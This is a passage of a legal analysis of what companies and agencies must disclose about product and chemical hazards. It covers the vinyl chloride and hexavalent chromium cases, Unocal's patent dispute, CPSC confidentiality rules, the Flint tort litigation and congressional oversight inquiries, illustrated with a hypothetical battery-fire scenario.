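The vinyl chloride industry faced this choice between silence and disclosure before section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act existed. Manufacturers make PVC plastic from vinyl chloride, a gas that American workers in 1973 could legally breathe at up to 500 parts per million (ppm). On January 30 of that year, the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), which researches workplace hazards and recommends standards, asked the public for information on 23 hazards, including vinyl chloride. *Worker Exposure to Vinyl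 Chloride in Vinyl Chloride and Polyvinyl Chloride Production* (Jones, 1977) gives NIOSH's own account of what followed.

The producers already knew more than scientists had published. The Italian researcher Luigi Viola had reported tumors in rats that breathed 30,000 ppm of vinyl chloride. European companies were paying another Italian, Cesare Maltoni, to test much lower doses. The Manufacturing Chemists Association's *Preliminary Notice of Meeting of the Technical Task Group*, a letter from October 1972, confirmed that European and American producers had agreed to share their cancer data. *Vinyl Chloride* (Sass, Castleman and Wallinga, 2005) reports that the industry heard in late 1972 that Maltoni had found primary cancers of the liver and kidneys at 250 ppm, half the legal limit for workers.

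The American producers planned a presentation to NIOSH, and an internal Union Carbide memo shows them deciding what to include. Wheeler (1973), in *Manufacturing Chemists Association Vinyl Chloride Research Projects*, reported a concern that one of the association's letters could look like "evidence of an illegal conspiracy by industry" if the government never received the information. The group pressed David Duffield of Imperial Chemical Industries, its European contact, to get permission to use the interim results.

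The group removed a recommended limit of 50 ppm from the presentation, because officials tended to cut such figures by a factor of ten and Union Carbide said no resin plant could operate at 5 ppm. It also removed a small Dow study that had found more cancers among exposed workers than in the control group, though the numbers were low.

Accounts of the July 17 meeting conflict. Sass and colleagues write that the industry avoided mentioning Maltoni's findings. The World Socialist Web Site (2004), reviewing a book on the affair by the historians Gerald Markowitz and David Rosner, reports that lawyers had advised the companies not to volunteer the European work but to answer direct questions truthfully. The review also reports that a NIOSH participant's notes contain nothing about tumors at 250 ppm.

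*Vinyl Chloride Research Program* (Best, 1973), the trade association's confidential notes on the meeting, records Duffield telling NIOSH that the European tests had produced some tumors. When a NIOSH scientist asked about doses, he gave 250 ppm as the lowest level at which they had appeared. The association had an interest in recording that it had been open, but the notes are dated two days after the meeting and went to companies sponsoring the research, so an invented answer seems unlikely. Jones also confirms that the association disclosed preliminary European findings of tumors, though without giving a dose. The claim that the companies hid the European results altogether is probably wrong.

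The better criticism concerns what Duffield left out. According to the association's notes, he told NIOSH that the lung tumors in Viola's rats were secondary, meaning they had spread from cancers elsewhere in the body, and that there was so far no reason to suspect a threat to human health. The notes don't mention Maltoni or the organs in which his animals had developed primary cancers. If Duffield knew those details, his account was close to a half-truth, because it cast doubt on the published evidence while leaving out the new evidence that made it more worrying.

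The missing detail mattered because a NIOSH official who had heard about liver tumors in July 1973 would have had a reason to examine workers' livers. In January 1974 the manufacturer B.F. Goodrich told NIOSH that three workers at its plant in Louisville, Kentucky had died of angiosarcoma of the liver, a rare cancer that Maltoni had also found in his animals. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) cut the limit to 50 ppm that April and to an average of 1 ppm a year later. The industry had predicted plant closures, but Sass and colleagues report that virtually all US plants met the new limit in under two years.

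Under the reasoning in Safavian's case, leaving out the liver tumors would probably not have been criminal concealment, because no statute specifically required the companies to disclose them. Congress added a disclosure requirement in 1976, in section 8(e) of the Toxic Substances Control Act. The EPA Environmental Appeals Board's *In re Elementis Chromium* (2015) traces that section to testimony that companies had withheld evidence that vinyl chloride and another chemical caused cancer.

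### Hexavalent chromium and the study OSHA did not get

The rulemaking on hexavalent chromium, which is used in metal plating, alloys and pigments, tested the new duty. Scientists had known for decades that inhaling it could cause lung cancer, but OSHA's limit of 52 micrograms per cubic meter of air came from a 1943 recommendation meant to prevent holes in workers' noses. In 1993, a union and the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen petitioned for a much lower limit, and a court eventually ordered OSHA to issue a rule by early 2006.

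The industry had meanwhile commissioned a study of workers at four modern plants, two in the United States and two in Germany, where exposures were lower than in older factories. In *Selected science* (2006), Michaels, Monforton and Lurie report that they obtained the protocol and final report after finding a bankruptcy case involving the foundation that administered the study. According to the protocol, the four plants should be combined because earlier studies had been too small to be informative.

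The final report reached the sponsors in 2002. In one of its analyses, workers had 1.66 times the lung cancer deaths expected from rates in the general population. In another, the odds of dying of lung cancer were about 20 times as high in the most exposed group as in the least exposed group in the same plants, and 4.9 times as high in the middle group. The middle group's average exposures began just above the 1 microgram limit that OSHA proposed in 2004. The estimates were imprecise because there were so few deaths, and the true figure for the middle group could plausibly have been anywhere from 1.5 to 16.

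The researchers published the American and German results separately. The American paper had only three lung cancer deaths and found no increase in risk. The German paper merged the low and middle exposure groups, so the middle group's higher risk no longer appeared. The researchers said they split the results because a journal had rejected the German part and because one country had measured exposure with air samples and the other with urine samples. Michaels and colleagues find this hard to reconcile with the protocol, which had stressed the importance of combining the plants. Their employers were not neutral (Lurie's, Public Citizen, had petitioned for the lower limit), but the protocol supports them on this point.

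When OSHA proposed its rule, it asked for newer data on one of the American plants and for other studies of workers with low exposure. The industry did not give it the four-plant report. Three trade associations cited the American paper after the hearings, and one of them, the Society of the Plastics Industry, added that the only excess deaths it had learned of in the German plants were in the most exposed group. That was a deliberate half-truth only if the association knew about the original analysis, and nobody has shown that it did.

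Elementis, a chromium producer, had received the full report in October 2002, while an earlier OSHA request for such data was still open. The company repeatedly attacked OSHA's reliance on a different study, by the EPA scientist Herman Gibb, in its comments without mentioning the one it had. EPA read about the undisclosed study in the *Washington Post* in 2006, subpoenaed it in August 2008 and had it by November. In 2010 the agency charged Elementis with violating section 8(e).

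An administrative law judge ruled against Elementis in 2013 and imposed a penalty of $2,571,800 for 2,211 days of violation. The sum included a ten percent increase for the company's attitude. The judge found that the company had acted in bad faith by withholding the study while "actively, roundly criticizing" the data the government was using.

The EPA Environmental Appeals Board reversed the decision in March 2015 and canceled the penalty. It agreed that the study supported a conclusion of substantial risk and that the statute's text alone would have required Elementis to report it immediately. But under EPA's own guidance, the agency already considered itself adequately informed of results that only corroborated a well-established harm. A new study counted as more than corroboration if it showed a more serious effect, a different effect, or the same effect at a lower dose.

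The Board found that the industry study showed none of these. Gibb had found a significant increase in lung cancer at a cumulative exposure of 15.6 micrograms per cubic meter, while the industry study showed one only at 325, about twenty times higher. This does not necessarily contradict the increase that Michaels and colleagues describe at low exposures, because the Board relied on comparisons with the general population, while their result came from comparing workers within the plants.

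The judge had thought the study reportable partly because its exposure data were valuable, but the Board did not treat value as the test. A firm could have data that a standard-setter had requested and still not have to report them under section 8(e), which, as EPA had interpreted it, required firms to report new information about a hazard, not data that would only help in choosing a limit. The Board's reading also makes a concealment charge over the OSHA comments hard to imagine, because the most obvious source of a duty to disclose did not apply and would have required reporting to EPA, not OSHA.

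The effect of the silence is hard to judge. Michaels and colleagues gave OSHA the report in June 2005, after the comment period had ended. OSHA took it as further evidence of cancer risk but did not think analyzing it would add information about low exposures. The final limit was 5 micrograms, five times the proposed limit, and OSHA justified it mainly by what employers could feasibly achieve. Earlier disclosure might not have changed the limit, but it would have let other participants use the industry's own data to answer Elementis's criticism of the Gibb study.

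### Unocal and the right to petition

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) made an unusually direct challenge when it accused the oil company Unocal of misleading officials during a rulemaking, though about a patent application rather than a hazard. Around 1990, California's Air Resources Board was writing a rule for cleaner gasoline. Unocal had researched how fuel composition affects emissions, and it applied for a patent in December 1990. It shared its results with the Board and told officials in August 1991 that it considered the data nonproprietary, but it did not mention the patent application.

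The Board adopted its rule that November, and refiners spent heavily to comply. In 1995 Unocal announced that it had a patent covering much of the gasoline the rule called for. It sued several large refiners and won damages of 5.75 cents a gallon on infringing fuel. The FTC charged in 2003 that the company had acquired monopoly power by deceiving the Board, and estimated that enforcing Unocal's patents could cost consumers more than $500 million a year.

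Unocal's statement about its data may have been literally accurate, because a company can give away its measurements and still own an invention based on them. The FTC objected that officials would naturally have understood the statement to mean that anyone could use the results for free. The battery company's claim to pass every UL test could mislead in the same way.

Unocal's main defense was that the First Amendment protects the right to petition the government. In *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), the Supreme Court held that railroads did not violate antitrust law by campaigning for laws that would hurt truckers, even though the campaign was deceptive. The Court extended the principle to lobbying of executive officials in *United Mine Workers v. Pennington* (1965). Under the *Noerr-Pennington* doctrine, people who try to influence government action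 are generally immune from antitrust liability for doing so, and many courts have extended this immunity to other civil claims.

The argument for immunity is serious. Everyone involved in a rulemaking knows that the participants are advocates. If competitors could sue over each selective comment, small firms and campaign groups might stop commenting, and judges would have to decide which argument had persuaded an agency. The comment process also lets opponents correct misleading claims without going to court.

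The usual reply starts from *California Motor Transport v. Trucking Unlimited* (1972), in which the Supreme Court said that misrepresentations tolerated in politics are not immune in adjudication. A rulemaking falls somewhere between politics and adjudication. The administrative law judge in Unocal's case considered the California proceeding political enough for immunity and dismissed the complaint in 2003.

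The full Commission reinstated the complaint against Unocal in July 2004. It reasoned that immunity need not cover deliberate misrepresentation outside the political arena, and that whether a proceeding counts as political depends on factors such as how much discretion officials have and how much they must rely on a participant for facts. The Commission never reached a final decision on whether Unocal had broken the law. In 2005, as Chevron was buying the company, Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the patents.

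The Commission's approach works best for facts that only the company can know. Opponents could answer Elementis's criticism of the Gibb study by reading the study, but no other commenter could have discovered Unocal's patent application, which was confidential at the time, or the battery company's laboratory result. When other commenters cannot correct a misleading statement, the argument for immunity is much weaker.

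Even so, silence does not count as misrepresentation under the exception. If Unocal had said nothing about its research, the FTC would have had a much harder case. Antitrust law also requires harm to competition, so it offers little to someone injured by a product whose maker misled a regulator. The right to petition is a weaker defense against a charge under section 1001, because courts have long accepted that Congress may punish deliberate lies to officials. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court struck down a law against falsely claiming military medals, but the main opinion did not question the ban on lying to the government. Prosecutors have also used a separate fraud conspiracy law to charge technical deception of a regulator, as they did over Boeing's statements to the Federal Aviation Administration.

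A company has less protection when it deals with a private standards body. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), makers of steel electrical conduit had packed a National Fire Protection Association meeting with new members to vote down a proposal approving plastic conduit. Many local governments routinely adopted the association's electrical code as law, but the Supreme Court denied the steel makers antitrust immunity because the association was a private body whose members included companies with a financial interest in the result. If the battery company misled a UL committee to keep a rival's safer design out of the standard, the right to petition might not protect it from an antitrust suit, even if the CPSC later made that standard mandatory.

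## What an agency that knows of a hazard must disclose

The CPSC learns of the charging fault when the battery company files its report on August 11, 2026, thirteen days before the comment period on the battery rule closes. The Commission might want to use the report to justify the rule, warn riders, or brief the senators working on the battery bill. Different laws govern each use, and some forbid disclosure.

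### What belongs in the rulemaking record

Courts first made agencies show their data in a dispute over cement dust. In December 1971 EPA limited dust from new cement plants to 0.30 pounds per ton of material fed into the kiln. It relied partly on tests at a Pennsylvania plant, but manufacturers did not get the details until the following April. An engineer then examined them for one manufacturer and concluded that emissions EPA had reported as 0.202 pounds in one test were really about 0.404, which was over the limit.

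In *Portland Cement Association v. Ruckelshaus* (1973), Judge Leventhal wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that an agency should not base a rule on data that, to a critical degree, only the agency knows. The court sent the rule back so that EPA could respond to an engineer's comments.

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) later tried to disclose only part of its evidence. In 2004 it issued a rule on internet service over power lines, which can interfere with radio signals. The FCC relied on five field studies by its own engineers but released them only after issuing the rule, with passages blacked out. One redacted page still had its heading, which began "New Information Arguing for Caution."

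After amateur radio operators sued, the court in *American Radio Relay League, Incorporated v. Federal Communications Commission* (Rogers, Tatel and Kavanaugh, 2008) ordered the FCC to release in full the studies it had relied on and take comments on them. An agency may explain why it gives no weight to part of a study, but it may not rely on the study while hiding the parts that count against its conclusion.

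This requirement does not clearly cover evidence of a hazard that the agency has but does not rely on. Judge Tatel noted in a separate opinion that agencies can keep a study out of the record by declining to rely on it. The CPSC could therefore defend its hot-charging test with the 227 incidents it has already published, without mentioning the battery company's report.

Tatel also pointed to a limit on that freedom. In *Kent County v. EPA* (1992), the same court made EPA add to the record internal documents showing what its experts thought about a question central to the case, although nothing suggested that EPA had left them out on purpose. Under Leventhal's opinion, good faith also requires EPA to mention in its reasons any significant environmental harm that it knows its proposal would cause. That duty would cover a dust filter that polluted a river, but probably not a danger that a proposed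 rule fails to address. The passage was also about EPA's duties under the Clean Air Act, so other agencies could argue that it does not bind them.

A court can also strike down a rule if the agency entirely failed to consider an important aspect of the problem, as the Supreme Court held in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). A serious hazard in the agency's own files could be such an aspect. But challengers can make this argument only if they know about the hazard, and courts normally hear it only after the negotiation has ended and the agency has issued the final rule.

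The disclosure requirement may not be secure. Judge Kavanaugh, who has since joined the Supreme Court, followed the precedent in the FCC case but thought it had a "shaky legal foundation." Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act does not mention disclosing studies, and in *Vermont Yankee* (1978) the Supreme Court told lower courts not to invent procedures for agencies. The majority replied that it was only enforcing the opportunity to comment that the Act already guarantees. Kavanaugh's position fits the Act's wording better, but the majority's makes more sense of the comment period, since people cannot usefully criticize a test they have not seen.

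### Hazards that come up in private meetings

An agency may also hear about a hazard in a private conversation. The leading case on such conversations is the D.C. Circuit's *Sierra Club v. Costle* (1981), which concerned EPA's 1979 emission limits for new coal-fired power plants. After the comment period closed, EPA officials met with coal companies, Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia, White House staff and President Carter. The Environmental Defense Fund complained that an "ex parte blitz" (a burst of one-sided lobbying) had led EPA to adopt a weaker ceiling on sulfur dioxide.

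The court upheld the rule. The Clean Air Act did not prohibit such meetings, and the judges thought officials who make general policy should be open to people with views on it. The Act required EPA to place documents of "central relevance" in a public docket, and the court thought important oral communications belonged there too. EPA did not have to docket its meeting with the President, as long as evidence in the record supported the rule.

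The CPSC is not writing its battery rule under the Clean Air Act, so that docket requirement does not apply. The CPSC's meetings policy generally requires staff to give seven days' notice of meetings with outsiders on matters of substantial interest and to let the public attend. But staff can close a meeting to protect proprietary data, and the company would probably describe its charging circuit as proprietary.

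### What delays or forbids a public warning

Section 6(b) of the Consumer Product Safety Act delays the Commission's release of information that would let the public readily identify a manufacturer. Suppose a fire department writes to the Commission on August 12 about a garage fire and names the battery company's pack. Ordinarily, the Commission must send the company a summary at least 15 days before publishing the letter and give it a reasonable chance to comment. If the Commission sends the summary the same day, it can publish the letter on August 27 at the earliest, three days after comments on the rule close. Before publishing, it must also take reasonable steps to ensure that the letter is accurate and that publishing it is fair and serves the purposes of the Act.

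If the company claims that the letter is inaccurate and the Commission disagrees, the Commission must send a second notice and wait at least five days after the company receives it. The company can ask a federal court to block the release. If the Commission publishes something inaccurate or misleading that reflects badly on a product's safety, it must publish a retraction just as prominently. In 2008, Congress cut the first waiting period from 30 days to 15 and the second from ten days to five. The Commission can shorten them further by publishing a finding that public health and safety require it.

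These steps under section 6(b) apply to requests under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) as well as to the Commission's own announcements. The Supreme Court held this in *Consumer Product Safety Commission v. GTE Sylvania* (1980). Consumer groups had requested accident reports about televisions in 1974, and the manufacturers sued to stop the CPSC from releasing them.

Section 6(b)(4) lifts the notice requirements for information "in the course of or concerning" a rulemaking. For this purpose, a rulemaking begins when the Commission publishes a proposal or an advance notice. The Commission published its battery proposal in June, so it could add the fire department's letter to the docket in August without waiting 15 days.

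The company's own report has stronger protection. Under section 6(b)(5), the Commission may not disclose information that a firm submitted under section 15(b) unless one of these conditions applies:

- the Commission has issued a formal complaint alleging that the product is a substantial hazard;
- it has accepted a written settlement to deal with the product, such as a recall plan;
- the firm agrees to disclosure;
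- the Commission publishes a finding that public health and safety require disclosure on shorter notice than usual.

The paragraph also makes exceptions for imminent hazard lawsuits, products that the Commission reasonably believes violate a safety rule, and court proceedings, but not for rulemakings. The Commission could therefore have the best available evidence for its hot-charging test and be unable to show it to people commenting on the test.

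*Portland Cement* makes the problem worse. The Commission would have to disclose the company's report if it relied on it, so the easiest course is not to rely on it. Under the Commission's regulation, section 6(b)(5) does not cover information that staff obtain independently, so the Commission could instead buy some of the packs and test them. That would take time, and staff might not know which packs to buy without the report they cannot publish.

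Manufacturers defend section 6(b) by arguing that an unverified accident report can ruin a sound product and that firms report more readily when they expect confidentiality. Critics reply that delaying disclosure leads to deaths, and they often cite those in infant sleepers. In 2021, Representative Jan Schakowsky and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced legislation to repeal the section, but Congress did not pass it. The case for confidentiality is strongest while staff are checking a report and weakens once they accept that the hazard is real, because the firm already had a legal duty to report it.

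Other laws protect business information at every federal agency. Under the Trade Secrets Act, a federal employee who discloses trade secrets or similar confidential information without legal authority commits a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison and the loss of their job. The Act covers officials who test AI models as well as those who test batteries.

FOIA's Exemption 4 covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information. In *Food Marketing Institute v. Argus Leader Media* (2019), the Supreme Court held that information is confidential at least where its owner customarily keeps it private and gives it to the government under an assurance of privacy. The Court rejected an older test that required a showing of substantial competitive harm.

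Exemption 4 allows agencies to withhold information but does not require them to. The Trade Secrets Act usually prohibits the release, because courts have read it to cover nearly everything within the exemption. A company that expects an agency to release its information can sue to prevent it, in what is called a reverse FOIA suit. In *Chrysler Corporation v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that companies cannot sue directly under the Trade Secrets Act but can ask a court to set aside an agency's decision to release information in violation of it.

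These laws can keep safety information secret even when it concerns the public directly. In *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992), a public interest group wanted reports on incidents at nuclear plants. An industry institute had given the reports to the NRC voluntarily, and the D.C. Circuit let the NRC withhold them, partly because the institute might otherwise stop supplying them. By contrast, the Toxic Substances Control Act generally denies confidential treatment to health and safety studies of chemicals, although it protects details that would reveal how a company makes a chemical. If the battery fault were a chemical hazard, commenters would have a much better chance of seeing the laboratory result.

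### When an agency has to warn the public

The Consumer Product Safety Act sets no deadline for the Commission to warn anyone. Most safety statutes give agencies similar discretion. NHTSA used its discretion in 2011, when it said nothing publicly for months about a fire in a Chevrolet Volt it had crash-tested.

Drinking water law is stricter because of what happened in Flint, Michigan. In April 2014 officials switched the city's supply to the Flint River without treating the water to control corrosion, and lead leached from old pipes. EPA staff learned of high lead levels in early 2015, while the agency was revising its national rule on lead in drinking water. EPA did not issue an emergency order until January 2016. Its inspector general later found that the agency had enough information and authority to issue one in June 2015.

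In December 2016 Congress amended the Safe Drinking Water Act. A utility must now warn its customers within 24 hours of learning that lead has exceeded EPA's action level, if short-term exposure could seriously harm their health. If neither the utility nor the state has issued the warning, EPA must do it within 24 hours of learning about the problem.

Congress also set rules for test results from individual homes. If EPA obtains a result above the action level from someone other than the utility or the state, it must forward the result to both. The utility then has a set period to tell the household. If the utility doesn't, EPA must consult the governor and inform the household itself.

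Unlike section 6(b), this duty takes effect at a measured level of lead, so EPA cannot postpone the warning by continuing to study the danger. The law also names who must act if the first party fails to, and it makes no exception for periods when EPA is revising the lead rule.

Such a duty is harder to write for a battery. Laboratories have measured lead in water against an agreed number for decades, but the CPSC would have no comparable number to use on August 12 in deciding whether two scorched packs justified a national warning. Congress could still set a deadline for deciding whether to warn, which would leave the judgment to the Commission but stop it from delaying the decision indefinitely.

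### What Congress hears without asking

No general statute requires an agency to tell Congress about a hazard while members are negotiating a bill. Agency staff often give committees technical advice on draft legislation, but they have no general duty to disclose everything relevant in their files. An official who lies to Congress faces much the same risk of prosecution as a company witness who lies.

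Most executive agencies must also clear their testimony with the White House's Office of Management and Budget, so an official may need permission to raise a hazard. By statute, however, the CPSC can send its testimony and legislative recommendations to Congress without prior approval.

Congress requires agencies to disclose certain events without being asked. Under the Federal Information Security Modernization Act of 2014, an agency must notify several congressional committees within seven days of having a reasonable basis to conclude that a "major incident" has affected its information systems. OMB's definition includes incidents likely to cause demonstrable harm to national security, the economy, or public health and safety. If hackers stole the CPSC's files on battery fires, the agency might have a week to tell Congress about the theft, but the fires themselves would not trigger any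 such deadline.

Section 208 of the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974 requires the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to report "abnormal occurrences" to Congress every year. These are unscheduled events that the NRC considers significant for public health or safety. For each event, the report must give the date and place, the nature and probable consequences, the causes, and any action taken to prevent a recurrence.

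An annual report can come too late to help legislators working on a bill. The NRC could wait until 2027 to report to Congress on an event from October 2025, the first month of the 2026 fiscal year. But section 208 also requires the NRC to publicize the date, place, nature and probable consequences of an abnormal occurrence as widely as reasonably possible within 15 days of receiving information about it. Legislators who follow the NRC's public notices should therefore learn of an event long before the annual report.

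Congress can get much more information when it asks for it. Section 6 of the Consumer Product Safety Act does not allow the CPSC to withhold information from an authorized committee or subcommittee, though the Commission must tell a manufacturer when a committee requests material the manufacturer has marked confidential. FOIA's exemptions likewise do not authorize agencies to withhold information from Congress. Both provisions help an individual senator less, because executive agencies generally treat only a committee or its chair as speaking for Congress. The sponsor of the battery bill might need a committee chair's help to see the company's report.

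A request also depends on someone knowing what to ask for. Agency employees can help, because federal law protects their right to give information to Congress. The Whistleblower Protection Act also protects employees who reveal a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety, unless a law specifically prohibits the disclosure. In *Department of Homeland Security v. MacLean* (2015), the Supreme Court held that only a statute, not an agency regulation, counts as such a law. Section 6(b)(5) is a statute, so a CPSC engineer who gave the battery report to a newspaper would still be taking a serious risk, while giving it to a committee would be much safer.

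### Suing an agency that stayed silent

People injured by a hazard that an agency knew about can sue the government under the Federal Tort Claims Act of 1946 for the negligence of federal employees, if a private person would be liable in the same circumstances under state law. The Act keeps the government's immunity for some claims, most importantly through the *discretionary function exception*, which protects decisions that involve policy judgment, even if the official abused their discretion.

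The Supreme Court set out a two-part test for the discretionary function exception in *Berkovitz v. United States* (1988). A court first asks whether the official had any choice. If a statute, regulation or policy prescribed a specific course of action, the exception does not apply. If the official did have a choice, the court asks whether that type of decision can rest on social, economic or political policy.

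An agency's decision not to warn people about a hazard often meets both parts of the test. In *Allen v. United States* (1987), people who had lived downwind of nuclear tests in Nevada argued that the government had failed to warn them about fallout. A trial judge found the government negligent, but a federal appeals court reversed his decision because it considered the government's choices about public safety discretionary.

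If a rider died in October from the fault that the battery company had reported in August, the family would probably have the same difficulty, because under Section 6(b) the Commission weighs accuracy, fairness and public safety before it names a manufacturer, and that looks very much like a policy judgment. In 1976 Congress allowed suits over the Commission's misrepresentations and its grossly negligent use of discretion, but only for conduct before 1978.

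Flint residents have done better than most plaintiffs. In 2019 Judge Linda Parker refused to dismiss their claims against EPA. According to the Associated Press' *Judge says US government can be sued for Flint water crisis*, she wrote that EPA employees knew lead was leaching from the pipes and that Michigan regulators were misleading residents about the water. She did not decide whether EPA had been negligent.

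Judge Judith Levy, who has a separate group of cases, reached the same result in 2020. According to *Walters et al v. Flint et al* (US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2022), she ruled that Michigan law would permit a finding of liability and that neither the discretionary function exception nor the misrepresentation exception protected EPA.

The government answers that the Safe Drinking Water Act gives EPA significant discretion in responding to problems with water systems, according to Mealey's *Government Insists Flint Minor Bellwether Plaintiffs' Case Should Be Dismissed* (2025). The Act provides that EPA "may" use its emergency powers, which supports the government, but also that EPA "shall" notify the state and the utility when it finds a violation and help them comply, which supports the residents on the first part of the test.

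Parker rejected the government's argument again in January 2025, finding that EPA's decisions had involved "professional and scientific judgments," not competing policy considerations, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Must Face Negligence Claims Over Flint Water Crisis Response* (2025). If higher courts accept that distinction, it could matter well beyond drinking water. An agency could be liable for negligence when it decides whether a laboratory result is sound, because that is a technical judgment, but deciding whether publishing the result would unfairly damage a company would still be policy. Officials often make both decisions at once, and the government will naturally describe the whole as policy.

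The residents must also show that a private person could be liable for the same conduct. They rely on the Good Samaritan doctrine, under which someone who undertakes to protect others can be liable for doing it carelessly. In September 2025 Judge Parker let nine of eleven test plaintiffs continue on this basis, finding that they had relied on the government's promise to protect their water, according to Mealey's *Judge Declines To Nix Flint Tort Claims* (2025). The doctrine significantly limits claims about silence, because an agency that never undertook to protect anyone may owe them nothing.

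The misrepresentation exception can also bar claims that the government gave out wrong information or failed to pass on information it had. Plaintiffs can avoid it by showing that officials were careless in a separate task. Mealey's *Judge Rebuffs Government's Bid To Dismiss Flint Lead Contamination Lawsuit* (2026) reports that in January 2026 the court in Ann Arbor held that the Flint claims were properly about negligence. A claim that the CPSC had merely failed to publish a report would be easier for the government to characterize as misrepresentation.

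A test case for children in Flint went to trial before a judge in early 2026. The trial lasted more than a month and ended in March, and both sides then filed hundreds of pages of proposed findings (Dorsey, 2026, *EPA, Flint Plaintiffs Clash Over Facts After Bellwether Trial*). In the Detroit cases, *Judge Says Government May Appeal Rulings In Flint Water FTCA Lawsuit* (Mealey's, 2026) reported in April that Parker had let the government appeal her rulings on the discretionary function exception and the Good Samaritan doctrine to the Sixth Circuit. The litigation was still going on in September, when a judge let the plaintiffs replace an expert witness (Dorsey, 2026, *Judge Allows Expert Swap in Flint Water Crisis FTCA Case*). More than a decade after the water crisis began, the courts have still not settled whether EPA must pay for its delay.

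### Reassurance after September 11

*Benzman v. Whitman* concerned the EPA's public statements about air quality after the attacks of September 11, 2001. A week after the attacks, EPA Administrator Christine Todd Whitman said she was glad to reassure New Yorkers that their air was "safe to breathe." The Union of Concerned Scientists' *World Trade Center Rescue Workers Believed EPA Ended Sick* notes that EPA's inspector general later found that the agency had lacked the information to judge air quality around the site. The collapse of the towers had released nearly 2,000 tons of asbestos.

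People who lived, worked or went to school nearby sued Whitman and EPA. They argued that Whitman had violated their constitutional right to due process by knowingly giving false assurances, and they asked the court to order EPA to test and clean their buildings. They did not sue under the Federal Tort Claims Act. Their complaint quoted the inspector general's finding that White House officials had persuaded EPA to add reassuring statements to its press releases and delete cautionary ones.

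In *Benzman, et al. v. Whitman, et al* (2008), the Second Circuit ordered the trial court to dismiss the whole complaint. The judges noted that no court had held an official liable for denying due process by issuing press releases. They thought Congress was better placed to decide who should pay after a disaster. They also concluded that Whitman had faced competing considerations, including the White House's advice, and that her conduct did not "shock the conscience" because nobody alleged she had meant to hurt anyone.

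This reasoning favors officials, because political pressure to omit a warning counts among the considerations that excuse omitting it. It is also narrower than people sometimes assume. In *Benzman*, the court applied the discretionary function provision of the Stafford Act, the disaster relief law, so it did not decide how the Tort Claims Act applies to an agency's silence.

The Second Circuit's order ended the lawsuit. Congress later created health care and compensation programs for people exposed to the dust, and applicants do not have to prove that EPA misled them. A similar lawsuit would have even less chance now, because in *Egbert v. Boule* (2022) the Supreme Court made it very difficult to seek damages from individual federal officials for new types of constitutional violation.

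Courts have split on constitutional claims against state and local officials. The Sixth Circuit let Flint residents sue officials for allegedly exposing them to water the officials knew was contaminated. On September 4, 2026, the full Fifth Circuit voted 10 to 5 against residents of Jackson, Mississippi, who said their city had known about lead in the water and assured them it was safe. Grist's *Federal court rules there is no constitutional right to safe drinking water* quotes the majority's view that there is no constitutional "right to truthful information from officials during a public health crisis." State health officials had also found high lead levels in Jackson in 2015 and waited six months to tell residents, according to Mother Jones' *You don't have a right to safe drinking water, US court rules* (2026).

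The Fifth Circuit majority found the Sixth Circuit's Flint decision unpersuasive. Revolt's *Jackson water ruling raises a surprising question* reports that the majority left Jackson's residents free to pursue other remedies, including tort claims.

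## How congressional inquiries judge delay

The battery company could report its charging fault on time, tell no lies and still face an *oversight inquiry*. This is an investigation by a legislative committee or its members into the conduct of a firm or agency. Suppose a rider dies in October 2026 and a House committee wants to know why the public had never heard about the laboratory result of July 27. The committee can blame the company for keeping silent without showing that anyone broke the law, even if it also concludes that the law allowed too much silence.

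### From the first letter to a referral

The Constitution does not mention congressional investigations, but in *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927) the Supreme Court held that Congress may compel people to provide information because it cannot legislate sensibly without it. An inquiry must therefore concern a subject on which Congress could legislate. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Court warned that Congress has no power to expose people's affairs merely for the sake of exposure. An inquiry into battery fires would easily meet this requirement, especially while a battery bill was pending.

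Most inquiries begin with a letter to a chief executive or agency head. The letter contains questions, a deadline of perhaps two weeks and an instruction to preserve relevant documents. OpenAI received such letters in 2026 about its AI agents. A letter has no legal force, but companies usually answer because refusing looks bad and may lead to a subpoena.

Requests for documents often come in the same letter. In its inquiry into the Boeing 737 MAX airliner, the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote 23 letters, 12 of them requesting records, and received about 600,000 pages, according to its report *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). A request to the battery company would probably cover the laboratory report, the customer complaints from May, drafts of its comments to the CPSC and its lobbyist's notes. Investigators value drafts and emails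 because they show what employees thought before the outcome was known.

Staff then interview employees in private, usually with lawyers present and a stenographer transcribing. Witnesses often take no oath, but lying to the investigators can still be a crime. If a company refuses to provide documents or witnesses, the committee can issue a subpoena, which is a binding order.

Enforcing a subpoena is slow. Willfully defying one is a misdemeanor punishable by one to twelve months in jail. In practice, though, the full House or Senate must vote to refer the case, and the Justice Department then decides whether to prosecute. Congress can also ask a court to order compliance. In 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to sue the chief executive of Backpage, a classified advertising website, who had ignored a subpoena. About five months later, a federal judge ordered him to comply.

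A hearing puts a company's leaders on the record in public, but it is a poor way to settle technical questions because each member normally has five minutes and may spend most of it on a speech. The House Committee on Oversight and Reform's *Sleeping Danger* (2021), the transcript of a hearing on a Fisher-Price infant sleeper, contains a typical exchange. The chairwoman asked the head of Mattel, which owns Fisher-Price, how much revenue the product had brought in. He began to say he did not have the figure with him, and she cut him off and gave her own.

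The committee may publish interim findings, as the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure did in *The Boeing 737 MAX Aircraft* (2020), six months before the final report. If investigators think they have found a crime, the committee can refer the matter to the Justice Department. Prosecutors can ignore the referral, and they can also open a case without one.

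### Who can compel an answer

House rules let committees and subcommittees issue subpoenas, and most committees let the chair issue them alone. Many Senate committees require a vote or the agreement of the senior minority-party member. The majority party largely controls subpoenas in both chambers because it holds the chairs and most of the seats.

Minority members, and majority members who do not chair a committee or subcommittee, can only request information. Senator Gillibrand, whose party was in the minority in 2026, could write to the battery company about the scorched packs, but the company could lawfully decline to reply. It might still answer because she sponsored the battery bill and could one day chair a committee.

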